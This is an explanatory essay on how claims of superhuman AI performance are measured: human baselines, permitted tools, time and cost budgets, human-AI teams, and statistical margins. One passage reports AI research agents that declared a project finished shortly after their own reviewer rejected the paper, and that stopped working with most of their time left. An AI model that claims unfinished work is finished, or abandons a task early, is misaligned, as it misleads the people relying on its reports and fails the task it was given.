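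The successor, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, and it scores players partly on how few actions they need. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 members of the public took part. The foundation first used the second-best player on each level as the baseline, but found that a lucky early choice could make this baseline unreasonably strict, so it switched to the median player. This and a second scoring change raised human and AI scores by only about half a percentage point.

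"Median player" is still a little misleading. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on visual reasoning, explains that the baseline covers only people who completed the level. In one game, two of 12 players reached the end, so the baseline for its last level rests on those two. *Think Fast* (2026) similarly estimated how long people need for various problems using only successful attempts, which were 495 of 733. Leaving out failed attempts makes humans look faster than they are if the people who fail are generally slower, as seems likely.

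*VISTA* also uses the label "human reference" for different groups of people. The reference is a first-time player from the general public for ARC-AGI-3, the median of 106 online participants for a second set of games, and the average of 16 university graduates for a set of visual puzzles.

### SuperGLUE in 2023

SuperGLUE, a set of ten English language-understanding tasks, was one of the main tests of language models in the years before ChatGPT. By 2023 the best systems led humans on six of the ten tasks, and the human baseline was eighth on the leaderboard. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, investigated where the human scores came from. Four of the tasks show how much the methods varied:

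| Task | Questions humans answered | How the evaluators combined answers | Human score | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | 100, or 3% of the test | majority vote of five | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 500 of 3,000 | majority vote of five | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| MultiRC: questions about a paragraph | all 166 | majority vote of four | 81.8 | 89.6 |
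| WiC: does a word have the same sense in two sentences? | 300 of 1,400 | average of individual scores | 80.0 | 77.7 |

The small samples alone make some of the leads uncertain. With 100 questions, a score of 89% has a 95% margin of error of about six points. The best system led by 3.4 points on BoolQ, so the humans might have been ahead if they had answered the whole test.

The humans used for comparison also differed by task. The BoolQ comparison used the vote of five crowd workers, all of whom had scored at or above the median in a training round. The WiC comparison used individual annotators, and the human lead there would probably have been larger if they had voted.

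Pay may have mattered too. Workers on ReCoRD, a reading task on which the best system led by 4.7 points, earned an average of $3.60 an hour, compared with $23.75 on BoolQ and five other tasks. Some of the official answers were wrong. One passage described shower gel as an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but according to the answer key, it is bad to wash your hair with it. A careful reader would be marked wrong on that question, while a system trained on similar data may match the key because it has picked up the habits of whoever wrote it.

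Voting and screening raised the human scores, while low pay and bad answer keys probably lowered them, so these problems didn't all favour the machines. Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence that the systems were superhuman, and that nobody had shown humans to be better either. That seems right for the specialised systems of the time. Their results don't cover current models, but an evaluator could repeat every one of these mistakes today.

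### What evaluators should report

In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed the human baselines used in AI evaluations and produced a checklist for designing and reporting them. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main failings from that review: small samples of whoever was available, different test questions for humans and models, and no measure of uncertainty. Wei and colleagues recommend calculating in advance how many people a study needs to detect a difference large enough to matter.

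STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, draws on their work. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. If a developer compares a model with humans, the standard calls for

- the number of participants, their qualifications, and how the evaluators recruited them
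- their scores, with a measure of uncertainty
- any differences between the human test and the AI test
- how much time and which resources the participants had, and what motivated them to do well.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented study of 15 biologists, who average 62% (95% confidence interval about 52% to 72%). The microbiologists among them average 71% on questions about pathogens and 58% on questions about delivery mechanisms. An AI that scored 65% on every topic would be slightly above the average expert, though well within the confidence interval, and below the microbiologists on pathogens. In practice, professionals usually refer a problem to the relevant specialist, so "better than the average biologist" is a weaker claim than "better than the profession".

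Developers often leave such details out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was good. When Reed and colleagues compared it with published scores from human experts, the model was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three.

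Reed and colleagues disclose that even this comparison had a flaw. On the virology test, the experts had to identify every correct option, while the model had to pick only one. OpenAI's o3 model scored 59% on the easier version and 44% on the harder one.

The standard covers a single field, and it measures how well developers report a baseline, not how good the baseline is. A developer could satisfy much of it by fully describing a sample of three colleagues, which would at least tell readers who the "experts" were.

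### Samples and scales that represent more people

Most baselines so far come from people who were easy to recruit. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to American high school. Participants would do the same tasks as the AI, with the same instructions and tools. Evaluators would then report the share of the sample that the system outperforms on each of ten mental abilities, such as memory, attention and reasoning.

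The education requirement is a judgement call. Burnell and colleagues want to know how systems will perform in real situations, which often involve knowledge people gain at school. Including adults with less schooling would probably lower the human scores and make the AI look better by comparison.

A representative sample of adults suits claims about typical adults, but it contains very few experts. If one adult in 10,000 is a virologist, a sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including any, so a smaller sample of virologists is much more useful for a claim about virology. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability, and they would want to scrutinize even a system at the 99th percentile on everything further.

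Romero and colleagues have a more ambitious aim, to place AI results on scales that refer to the whole world's population. They rate test questions on 18 kinds of demand, such as attention or knowledge. A question's level *L* depends on *p*, the share of all living people who would answer it correctly:

$$L = -\log_B p$$

If the base *B* is 10, one person in 100 can answer a level 2 question, and one in 1,000 can answer a level 3 question. The researchers found that the base varies by ability, and they estimate it at about 17 for attention and 5.1 for knowledge. At those values, about one person in 4,900 can answer a level 3 question that tests attention, and about one in 130 can answer one that tests knowledge. Far fewer people would therefore match an AI at level 3 on both in attention than in knowledge.

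Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so *p* has to be an estimate. Romero and colleagues start with results from existing tests, including PISA and TIMSS, two international studies of schoolchildren. They give a language model a question, the success rate of the people who took the test, and a description of those people. The model then estimates the success rate for the whole world, allowing for differences in age, schooling and language.

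To check the method, the researchers had language models predict a full sample's results from those of one subgroup, such as the younger participants. On ICAR, a set of reasoning puzzles, the predictions were off by three to four percentage points on average, compared with nearly seven for the subgroup's unadjusted results. On TIMSS, the predictions were off by 12 to 16 points. Their correlation with the true results was about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup results, so the models seem to have made the estimates worse.

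This is a serious problem for a method meant to cover the world, because TIMSS results vary more between countries than those of the other test. Romero and colleagues report that errors grow with cultural distance, and warn that the models may apply Western norms to everyone. A common scale would let people compare results from tests that no human has taken. But for now, a claim such as "better than 99.9% of humanity" would rest mostly on a language model's unverified estimates for people nobody has tested.

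### When a human baseline costs too much

The usual objection to using good human baselines is that they take a lot of time and money. An AI can answer thousands of questions overnight, but people get tired, and experts charge a lot. *AwarenessBench* (2026) has 14,381 questions. Its human participants needed up to five hours to answer 153 of them, so at the slowest pace the full test would take one person about 470 hours.

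*AwarenessBench* gave a small sample of its questions, chosen to match the full test in difficulty, to 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers. It reports each group separately, which is good practice because readers can pick the comparison they care about. However, the groups are small. If individual scores have a standard deviation of ten points, each group's average has a 95% margin of error of about six points.

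*RAIL* (2026), a test of how well AI understands audio, shows how to compare models with humans fairly when humans answer only some of the questions. Twenty-four adults with normal hearing answered 640 of the test's about 6,000 questions, with two to five people answering each one. The researchers then calculated the models' scores on the same 640 questions. The SuperGLUE evaluators could have done this with little extra work, since the systems had already answered every question.

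Testing people can also be inexpensive compared with running an AI system. Payments to participants in the ARC-AGI-2 study totaled at most about $120,000. Chollet and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's strongest run on the earlier ARC-AGI-1 test, in late 2024, cost $20,000 per task. At that rate, a set of 100 tasks would cost $2 million. A developer that can afford such a run can also afford to test some people. The objection that human testing costs too much is much stronger for university researchers, and for tasks that take an expert several weeks.

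Sometimes a new baseline is impossible or pointless. McCaslin and colleagues accept high costs, legal restrictions and safety risks as reasons to go without one. They also accept going without one when the comparison would be uninformative, for example because weaker models have already far outscored experts. They ask developers to state the reason and give readers another point of reference.

One alternative is to use existing human results. Toromanoff and colleagues took their world records from a public website instead of recruiting people. Such results can support a claim of superhuman performance if the humans and the AI were tested under similar enough conditions.

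Evaluators can also compare the system with other AI systems. A claim such as "It solves 62% of these tasks, and its predecessor solved 47%" describes progress without a human comparison, but it can't show that the system is superhuman. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if developers only compare new models with recent ones, each step may look small while the overall level of capability becomes dangerous.

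A panel of experts can also decide in advance what a given score would mean. In another invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, eight biosecurity experts agree over three rounds of discussion that a score above 65% would be highly concerning. A developer could then report that its model had exceeded the panel's threshold. This is a claim about risk, which may be all a regulator needs, but it doesn't show how people would score on the same test.

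## What "unaided" allows: tools, time and money

A doctor who can look things up will usually get more diagnoses right than one who can't, so a claim of superhuman capability has to specify what the humans were allowed to use as well as who they were. Evaluators often describe people as *unaided*, but the word means little unless they list what they excluded. It may mean only that people had no AI. It may also exclude search engines, reference books, colleagues, or software such as a dose calculator. Each exclusion can lower the score the AI has to beat.

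The list should also include any aids the AI has, such as web search, a way to run code, a medical database, extra computation, or several attempts from which it submits the best. Even when reference books are banned, the AI keeps an advantage because it absorbed much of their content in training. Banning textbooks is still reasonable for comparing what each side has retained, since doctors have studied them too, but much less so for comparing who would give a patient the right diagnosis on an ordinary working day.

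### What happens if people can use anything

Allowing every tool creates the opposite problem, because no AI could then count as superhuman. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that "human performance" changes as better technology makes people more capable. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and having it do the task.

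Their remedy is to fix the date of the technology. To count as a superintelligence, a system would have to reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, each group working on a single problem for ten years. The experts would have only the technology and "cultural artifacts", such as textbooks, that were available in 2010. Each group would be about as large as a specialised research field, but Genewein and colleagues judge that it couldn't build a superintelligence and then use it. The AI would also have to be faster, perhaps ten or more times faster, which would give it a year at most.

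Nobody can run this comparison. If the group had 20,000 members, testing one problem would take 200,000 years of expert labour. But a cut-off date is also useful for much smaller claims, because evaluators can often look up what people had achieved by then. However, the date removes knowledge as well as tools. Biologists with 2010 textbooks wouldn't know about CRISPR gene editing, which dates from 2012, so an AI could beat them on some questions just by being up to date. For a claim about one axis, it is usually simpler to allow everything current except AI, and to name any AI tools that are exceptions.

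### Microsoft's test of medical diagnosis

The best-known dispute about unaided humans concerns MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested it on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them partly because they are hard and instructive.

The researchers turned each case into an interactive exercise. The doctor or AI starts with a summary of two or three sentences and can then ask questions, order tests, or give a final diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answers the questions and makes up plausible results for any test that the published case doesn't mention. Another model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the treatment would be largely the same as for the true diagnosis.

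MAI-DxO is software that makes one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one watches the cost, and one checks for mistakes.

The comparison group consisted of 21 doctors from the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They could order as many tests as they liked and take as long as they wanted, but they could not use search engines, language models or other outside sources.

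| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost of visits and tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a spending limit | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, without a limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI figures cover all 304. The AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set, so the difference in cases doesn't explain the gap. The best doctor got 41% right, a lower score than GPT-4o's.

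Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), reported that MAI-DxO got 85.5% of cases right and had lower testing costs than the doctors. Each claim is true of a different version. The version that got 85.5% right spent 2.4 times as much per case as the doctors did, and the version that spent less than the doctors got 79.9% right.

"Medical superintelligence" is a big label for this result, although King and Nori presented the work as a first step towards it and noted that the system was not approved for clinical use. They also wrote that AI can show clinical reasoning that in many respects exceeds that of any individual physician. The study didn't test that claim, because it included no specialists. A family doctor would normally refer a puzzling cancer case to an oncologist. Nori and colleagues also ask whether the fair comparison is with one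 doctor or with a whole hospital team.

In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) criticised the study for denying doctors textbooks, colleagues and other core resources of modern medicine. They also considered 21 generalists too few to support broad conclusions. This second criticism seems weaker, because the doctors made 764 diagnoses in total and a gap of about 65 percentage points is far too large to be luck. Recruiting 200 more generalists under the same rules would probably have given a similar result.

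The complaint about resources is stronger. Nori and colleagues had a good reason to ban search engines, because the cases are online and a doctor could have looked up the answer. They banned language models to measure the doctors' own ability. But a printed textbook or a colleague who hadn't read the case wouldn't have revealed the published answers. Microsoft banned these too because it wanted "a fair comparison to raw human performance", as King and Nori put it. That description is slightly odd, because the doctors worked alone while the AI simulated a panel of five. The panel wasn't the main cause of the AI's lead, though, since o3 got 78.6% right without it.

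The doctors may also have hurried. The researchers had asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each.

The results do support a claim that is narrower than "superintelligence" but still impressive: on difficult teaching cases from one journal, MAI-DxO was far more accurate than generalists who worked alone and from memory.

### Doctors with their usual resources

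Other studies have let doctors look things up. These studies used different cases, so they can't show how much the 20% would have risen, but they do show whether AI still outperforms the doctors.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial with 50 doctors, who had an hour to review up to six written cases. Those with conventional resources had a median score of 74% for diagnostic reasoning. The language model, working alone, scored 16 percentage points higher.

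In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked 101 American generalists to write treatment plans for cases drawn from real requests for advice that doctors had sent to specialists. Each generalist handled two cases with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked, including AI. They did better when allowed to use AI, but even the plans they wrote with GPT-5.4 scored lower than those of many AI systems working alone.

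*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares a model, RaDaR, with doctors in their normal jobs, who had colleagues, books and the patient in front of them. RaDaR was given the hospital records of 113 patients with rare diseases, one visit at a time. In 61% of cases, it listed the correct disease before the doctors first recorded suspecting it, and in another 26% it did so at the same visit.

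However, RaDaR could list up to ten diseases at each visit, and it used results from tests that a doctor had thought to order. The 61% is therefore weaker evidence of what RaDaR can do on its own than it appears. MAI-DxO had to choose its own tests, so its task was harder in that respect.

Together, these studies suggest that the missing aids explain some of MAI-DxO's lead but probably not most of it. Search engines in particular don't seem to close the gap. In a separate trial by Chen and colleagues, doctors with RaDaR and the internet were 21 percentage points more accurate than doctors with only the internet.

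### When more time changes the winner

A time limit can matter as much as a ban on textbooks. In 2024 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, released RE-Bench, a set of demanding AI research tasks that both AI systems and human experts attempted. According to Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for AI, the best AI systems scored four times as high as the experts when given two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the AI when given 32 hours.

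"AI outperforms experts at AI research" was therefore true on RE-Bench at two hours and false at 32. If *S*(*t*) is the score that each side reaches with a budget of *t* hours, the claim is really

$$S_{\text{AI}}(t) > S_{\text{human}}(t)$$

and it needs a value of *t*. The AI systems of the time made quick progress and then levelled off, while the experts kept improving.

A 2025 programming contest in Tokyo showed the same pattern. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model led for most of the ten-hour optimisation event at the AtCoder World Tour Finals before the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak overtook it and won.

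At the 2026 finals, which OpenAI sponsored, the company's system won the optimisation event, although the organisers had picked a problem meant to favour humans. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score. The system also won the seven-hour algorithms event with 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). It had no internet access, but it had software that let it use extra computation during the contest.

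The evidence for longer projects is more mixed. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and the same starting points as two human teams preparing conference papers. The agent completed a lot of the engineering, but experts rejected both of its papers.

More time doesn't help an agent that stops working. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports on two long runs that each used less than half of the budget for model use. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer rejected the paper again. Another ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and never changed its solution after that, though it had 110 hours left. This looks like a flaw that developers could fix, and stronger models have come out since.

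On RE-Bench in 2024, the experts overtook the AI somewhere between two and 32 hours. That crossover is now out of date, and no single number of hours has replaced it, because the result depends so much on the kind of work. In mathematics, AI has already solved problems that people had worked on for far longer than 32 hours. In 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force, which was one of the most famous open questions in the field.

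METR's better-known measure, the *time horizon*, doesn't answer this question. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that an AI can complete about half the time. As the blog emptysqua.re points out, METR gave people up to eight hours but set no time limit for the AI, so the two didn't work under equal time limits. The measure also needs harder tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the best models were close to the limit of what its expanded task set could measure.

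### Equal time and equal cost

An equal-time comparison gives both sides the same number of hours. This is the natural rule for a contest or an emergency, but it can hide a huge difference in effort, because a developer can run a thousand copies of an AI at once.

An equal-cost comparison gives both sides the same amount of money. If the budget is *B* dollars, a person who earns *w* dollars an hour can work for *B*/*w* hours, and an AI that costs *p* dollars an hour can run for *B*/*p* hours. The AI is ahead at equal cost if

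$$S_{\text{AI}}(B/p) > S_{\text{human}}(B/w)$$

The two rules can produce different winners. *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament* (Aliyeva, 2026) reports that an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI beat 804 people in a four-hour programming contest. Taking part cost Sakana about $1,300, mostly in fees for the models behind the agent. At $100 an hour, that would pay a programmer for 13 hours. The agent was better over four hours, but the contest didn't test whether it would beat a good programmer who had 13.

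Equal-cost results also go out of date quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively, that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a $1,300 run would cost about $80 two years later, while the programmer would probably be no cheaper. A claim based on equal cost should therefore include the date and the price.

A cost comparison should also include all the costs that matter to the buyer. Microsoft's figures cover visits and tests but leave out the cost of running the AI, which was reasonable because it came to about 15 cents per case. For AI systems that work for days on a research problem, that cost could make up most of the total.

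Even when the total amount of computation is fixed, an AI's result can depend on how that computation is divided. *Infrathon* (2026), a test of how well AI agents speed up the software that runs AI, compared one long run with the best of four short ones, using the same total hours on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. On the smallest components, the short runs reached 102.6% of the long run's performance, but long runs worked better on larger parts of the software. GPT-6 Astra did better with one long run on all six tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 did better with short runs on three. An evaluator who tried only one of these methods could therefore underestimate a model.

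Human contests now face the same issue. ISUCON is a Japanese competition in which teams have eight hours to make a web service faster, and in 2026 it allowed unlimited use of AI. whywaita (2026), one of the problem setters, explains in *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評* that the organisers feared a contest over who could spend most on coding agents, so they added difficulties that an agent couldn't find by reading the code, such as slow connections between continents. They didn't cap spending, though, so a team's rank may still partly reflect its budget.

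### Three claims about people and AI

"AI is better than doctors" can mean at least three things. Let *A* be the score of the AI alone, *H* the score of people without AI, *T* the score of people using the AI as they usually do, and *T*\* the score of the best possible combination of people and AI.

| Claim | Condition |
|---|---|
| The AI beats unaided humans | *A* > *H* |
| The AI beats humans who use AI | *A* > *T* |
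| Humans add nothing to the AI | *A* = *T*\* |

*T*\* can't be lower than *A*, because people can always pass on the AI's answer unchanged. If doctors who use an AI score lower than the AI alone, they must sometimes replace good answers with worse ones or ignore good advice. Their lower score doesn't show that they have nothing to contribute.

In the 2024 trial, doctors with a language model scored 76%, two points more than those without it, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The model alone scored about 90%, clearly beating both groups. The doctors who had the model could have gained about 14 points by copying its answers, so their score is weak evidence of what a well-run team could do.

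Wu and colleagues looked at this more directly. Doctors often left out valuable recommendations the AI had given them, and the AI missed appropriate steps the doctors had thought of. If the doctors had added the AI's valuable recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors and the AI. This calculation is a little generous, because a real doctor would have to tell the valuable recommendations from the bad ones, but it is still good evidence that humans had something to add. The doctors who used the AI averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it per case, so they could have used it much better.

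In one study of eye disease, some doctors improved on the AI. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) compared doctors' diagnoses before and after they saw the answer from AMIE, a medical AI from Google. AMIE's top diagnosis was correct in 83% of cases.

| Doctors | Before seeing AMIE's answer | After |
|---|---|---|
| Residents (still in training) | 90% | 89% |
| Fellows (training in a subspecialty) | 78% | 86% |
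| Consultants (senior specialists) | 83% | 87% |

All three groups ended up scoring above AMIE, but by margins small enough that chance could explain them. The least experienced doctors did best, which is odd and another reason not to read too much into a few points. Even so, AI helped specialists here without being better than they were.

Chess went through several of these stages. In 1998 Garry Kasparov beat Veselin Topalov 4–0 without computer help, then drew 3–3 with him a month later when both could consult a chess program. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mix of people and machines, finishing ahead of teams that included grandmasters. The best programs could already beat almost anyone by then, but using them skillfully still made a difference. Programs are now much stronger, and nearly all games in top-level correspondence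 chess, which allows them, end in draws. This makes it hard to tell whether the human players contribute anything.

Genewein and colleagues considered defining a system as superintelligent if it performed virtually the same alone as it did with a large group of people. They decided against this "human obsolescence" definition, partly because it might set the bar much higher. They also thought it would be misleading, because even if people could no longer improve the AI's thinking, somebody would still have to use it to produce things that people want.

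### When to use an unaided baseline

An unaided baseline is usually right for measuring what a model can do. If the humans use AI, their score rises whenever their assistant improves, so a model could lose its "superhuman" status without getting any worse. If the assistant is the model being tested, the comparison mostly measures what people add to it. Morris and colleagues compare models with unaided people for a similar purpose in their paper on jaggedness, but they call this a simplification because in practice both have tools such as calculators and search engines.

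The same baseline can mislead someone deciding how to organise work. A hospital considering an AI system already has doctors with textbooks, colleagues and probably some AI. It needs to know how well those doctors do now, how well they would do with the new system, and how well the system does alone. The hospital can't learn any of this from MAI-DxO's lead over doctors working from memory. The 2024 trial would be more useful, since it suggests that a hospital may gain very little by buying a language model and leaving doctors to work out how to use it.

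Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that AI researchers rely far too much on contests between AI and people. They would keep such contests for quick, cheap screening and use teams of real people and AI to test systems close to deployment, though they accept that this is slower and more expensive. Their best example is misuse. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon would use the AI as an assistant, so a test of the AI alone could seriously underestimate the danger. The relevant test compares people who have the AI with similar people who have only the internet.

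The conditions in Microsoft's study most resemble practice in a remote clinic, where a lone generalist has no specialist to call and few references. Nori and colleagues list such settings among those where their system might help most. Even there, the clinic would want to know how well the generalist does with the AI, and it would need a test on everyday complaints. Every patient in the Microsoft study was seriously ill, so nobody knows how often MAI-DxO would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold.

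## How far above human performance, and how it can be shown

MAI-DxO led the generalists by about 65 percentage points, a lead so large that its exact size hardly mattered. Most leads are smaller, and their size matters more because "better than humans" can mean anything from winning a six-game match by one point to never losing.

### Grades of performance

The roughest way to state a margin is to give a grade. A common scale has five:

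| Performance grade | Standing relative to the humans | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-human | worse than most of them | chess programs of 1966, against masters |
| Par-human | about level, winning some and losing some | a home computer's chess program in 1991, against strong amateurs |
| High-human | as good as exceptionally strong people | the best chess computers just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | better than all of them | chess engines in 2006 |
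| Optimal | no better performance is possible | draughts programs since 2007 |

A system's grade depends on which humans it is compared with. The home computer of 1991 was par-human relative to strong amateurs but sub-human relative to grandmasters. The top grade, however, compares the system with perfect performance, not with people. Draughts programs qualify because researchers proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, and a program that uses their results never loses.

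Some writers on AI alignment add two more grades. A system is *efficient* if human advice no longer improves its results, and *strongly superhuman* if it performs far above the human level. A calculator is strongly superhuman at arithmetic because it works billions of times faster than a person. A system can also be strongly superhuman because it relies on patterns that people don't understand. Some Go masters had thought they would need a head start of one or two stones to match a perfect player, but after AlphaGo they raised their estimate to about three or four.

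These grades don't form a single scale. People can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly in an afternoon, so a program that plays it perfectly is optimal but not superhuman. The Go program KataGo is far above any human in normal games, but it isn't efficient. It lost to opponents who lured it into forming a ring of stones, and a person who knew the trick could have seen the threat in time to correct its play.

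The difference matters to someone deciding whether to overrule a system. When a superhuman program makes a move that looks terrible to a person, the person may well be right if the program is not efficient, but has probably missed something if it is.

### Percentiles, z-scores and Elo ratings

A percentile is the share of the comparison group that the system outscores. It is easy to understand and needs no assumptions about how scores are spread, but it cannot exceed 100. If one AI narrowly beats the best of 200 people and another doubles that person's score, both outscore 100% of the sample.

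A z-score has no such limit. It gives the distance between the AI's score *x* and the human mean μ in units of σ, the standard deviation of human scores:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If people average 70 on a test with a standard deviation of 8, and an AI scores 94, then

$$z = \frac{94 - 70}{8} = 3$$

If human scores follow a bell curve, about one person in 740 scores 94 or higher, or about 1,350 people in a city of a million. An AI that scores 94 is therefore superhuman compared with the average person, but only at the high end of the human range for the city. The bell curve is also least reliable at the extremes, where superhuman claims apply.

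Elo ratings measure the margin through results against opponents, so nobody has to grade the individual moves. The formula for the expected share of the points, *E*, also works in reverse:

$$d = 400 \log_{10}\frac{E}{1-E}$$

A player who scores 64% against an opponent is about 100 Elo points stronger. A score of 91% corresponds to a lead of about 400 points, and 99% to about 800.

The Elo formula can't measure the rating gap between two players when one wins every game. If an engine beats a grandmaster 100 times out of 100, its true expected score is probably above 97%, which puts it at least 600 points ahead. Those games can't show whether the lead is 600 points or 1,600.

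Matches against stronger opponents can show how far an engine is above human performance. Suppose engine A scores 90% against a grandmaster, and engine B scores 90% against A. Each result corresponds to a lead of about 382 Elo points, so B should be about 763 points above the grandmaster and score almost 99% against them, even if the two never meet. This reasoning assumes that strength is a single quantity, which isn't always true. Some programs that beat the Go engine KataGo lose to human amateurs.

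When a task has natural units, they are often better than any of these measures. For example, "the system misses two tumours in a hundred, and radiologists miss eight" is more useful to a hospital than a z-score.

### Uncertainty about the humans

The human mean is itself an estimate. Suppose the mean of 70 came from 16 people. Its standard error is 8/√16, or 2 points, so the true mean is probably between about 66 and 74. If the test had 100 questions, the AI's score of 94 has a standard error of about 2.4 points. For the lead, the two combine as

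$$\sqrt{2^2 + 2.4^2} \approx 3.1$$

The lead is therefore 24 points, give or take about six. This is still a clear win, but a four-point lead on the same test would be within the margin of error.

The z-score is less certain than the lead, because 16 people are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely. Its true value could plausibly be from about 6 to 12, so even if the lead is exactly 24 points, *z* could be anywhere from 2 to 4. One person in 44 would match the AI at *z* = 2, but only about one in 30,000 at *z* = 4. With 100 people, the range for *z* narrows to about 2.6 to 3.4. Showing how rare the AI's performance is among humans therefore requires many more people than showing that the AI is above average.

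### Test ceilings

The maximum score on this test is 100, so no system can achieve a *z* above 3.75, however capable it is. The ceiling is even lower relative to experts. If they average 96 with a standard deviation of 2, a perfect score is only two standard deviations above their mean.

A perfect score can also hide large differences between systems. On a test of 50 questions, a system that averages one mistake per 100 questions has a 61% chance of a perfect score, and one that averages one per 1,000 has a 95% chance. If both get perfect scores, the test can't show that one makes mistakes ten times as often as the other. Fifty correct answers show only that the true error rate is probably below about 6%.

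Evaluators can respond by adding questions, measuring speed, or, most often, writing harder questions. Writing harder questions works as long as somebody can write them and mark the answers correctly.

### When the answer key is wrong

Suppose 10% of the answers in the key to a yes/no test are wrong. A system that is always right will score 90%. A person who is right 95% of the time, and whose mistakes all match errors in the key, will score 95% and appear to beat the perfect system.

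This is plausible because the people who take a test often resemble those who wrote its answer key. The SuperGLUE question about washing your hair with shower gel had a wrong answer of this kind.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) describes a way to show that a system is superhuman without a perfect answer key. The method applies to classification, where the task is to pick one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for the tone of a sentence. Several people label the same items, and the method then calculates the highest accuracy the average annotator could have and the lowest accuracy the model could have. If the model's lowest possible accuracy is above the average annotator's highest, the model is better than the average annotator.

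The human maximum comes from how often people disagree. When two annotators give different labels, at least one must be wrong. Let *K* be the number of annotators, ℓ*ᵢ* the label from annotator *i*, and ℓ⋆ the true label, which nobody has to know. Then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(\ell_i = \ell_\star) \;\le\; U = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(\ell_i = \ell_j)}$$

The left side is the annotators' average accuracy, and the right side is the square root of their average rate of agreement. For example, if the annotators agree 81% of the time, their average accuracy can't be higher than 90%.

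Two annotators who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. The proof then assumes that if one annotator is right about an item, the others are no less likely than usual to be right. The chance that two annotators are both right is therefore at least the product of their individual accuracies. Averaging over all pairs and taking the square root gives the limit.

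The model's minimum is how often its label, ℓ*_M*, matches ℓ*_G*, the annotators' combined label, which may be their majority vote:

$$L = P(\ell_M = \ell_G) \;\le\; P(\ell_M = \ell_\star)$$

This step assumes that when the combined label is wrong, the model is more likely to choose the true label than any particular wrong one. If so, the model loses at least as much credit on correct answers marked wrong as it gains on wrong answers that match the combined label.

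Xu and colleagues applied the method to published results on two sets of English sentences, SNLI and SST. The SNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The SST task is to rate how positive a sentence is, using either two labels or five.

| Task | Maximum for the average annotator | Minimum for the best model listed | Confidence that the model is better |
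|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, five annotators | 90.4% (estimate: 87.9%) | 91.9% | 99.99% |
| SST with two labels, three annotators | 96.0% (estimate: 93.9%) | 97.1% | 62% |
| SST with five labels, three annotators | 79.0% (estimate: 66.0%) | 59.1% | not certified |

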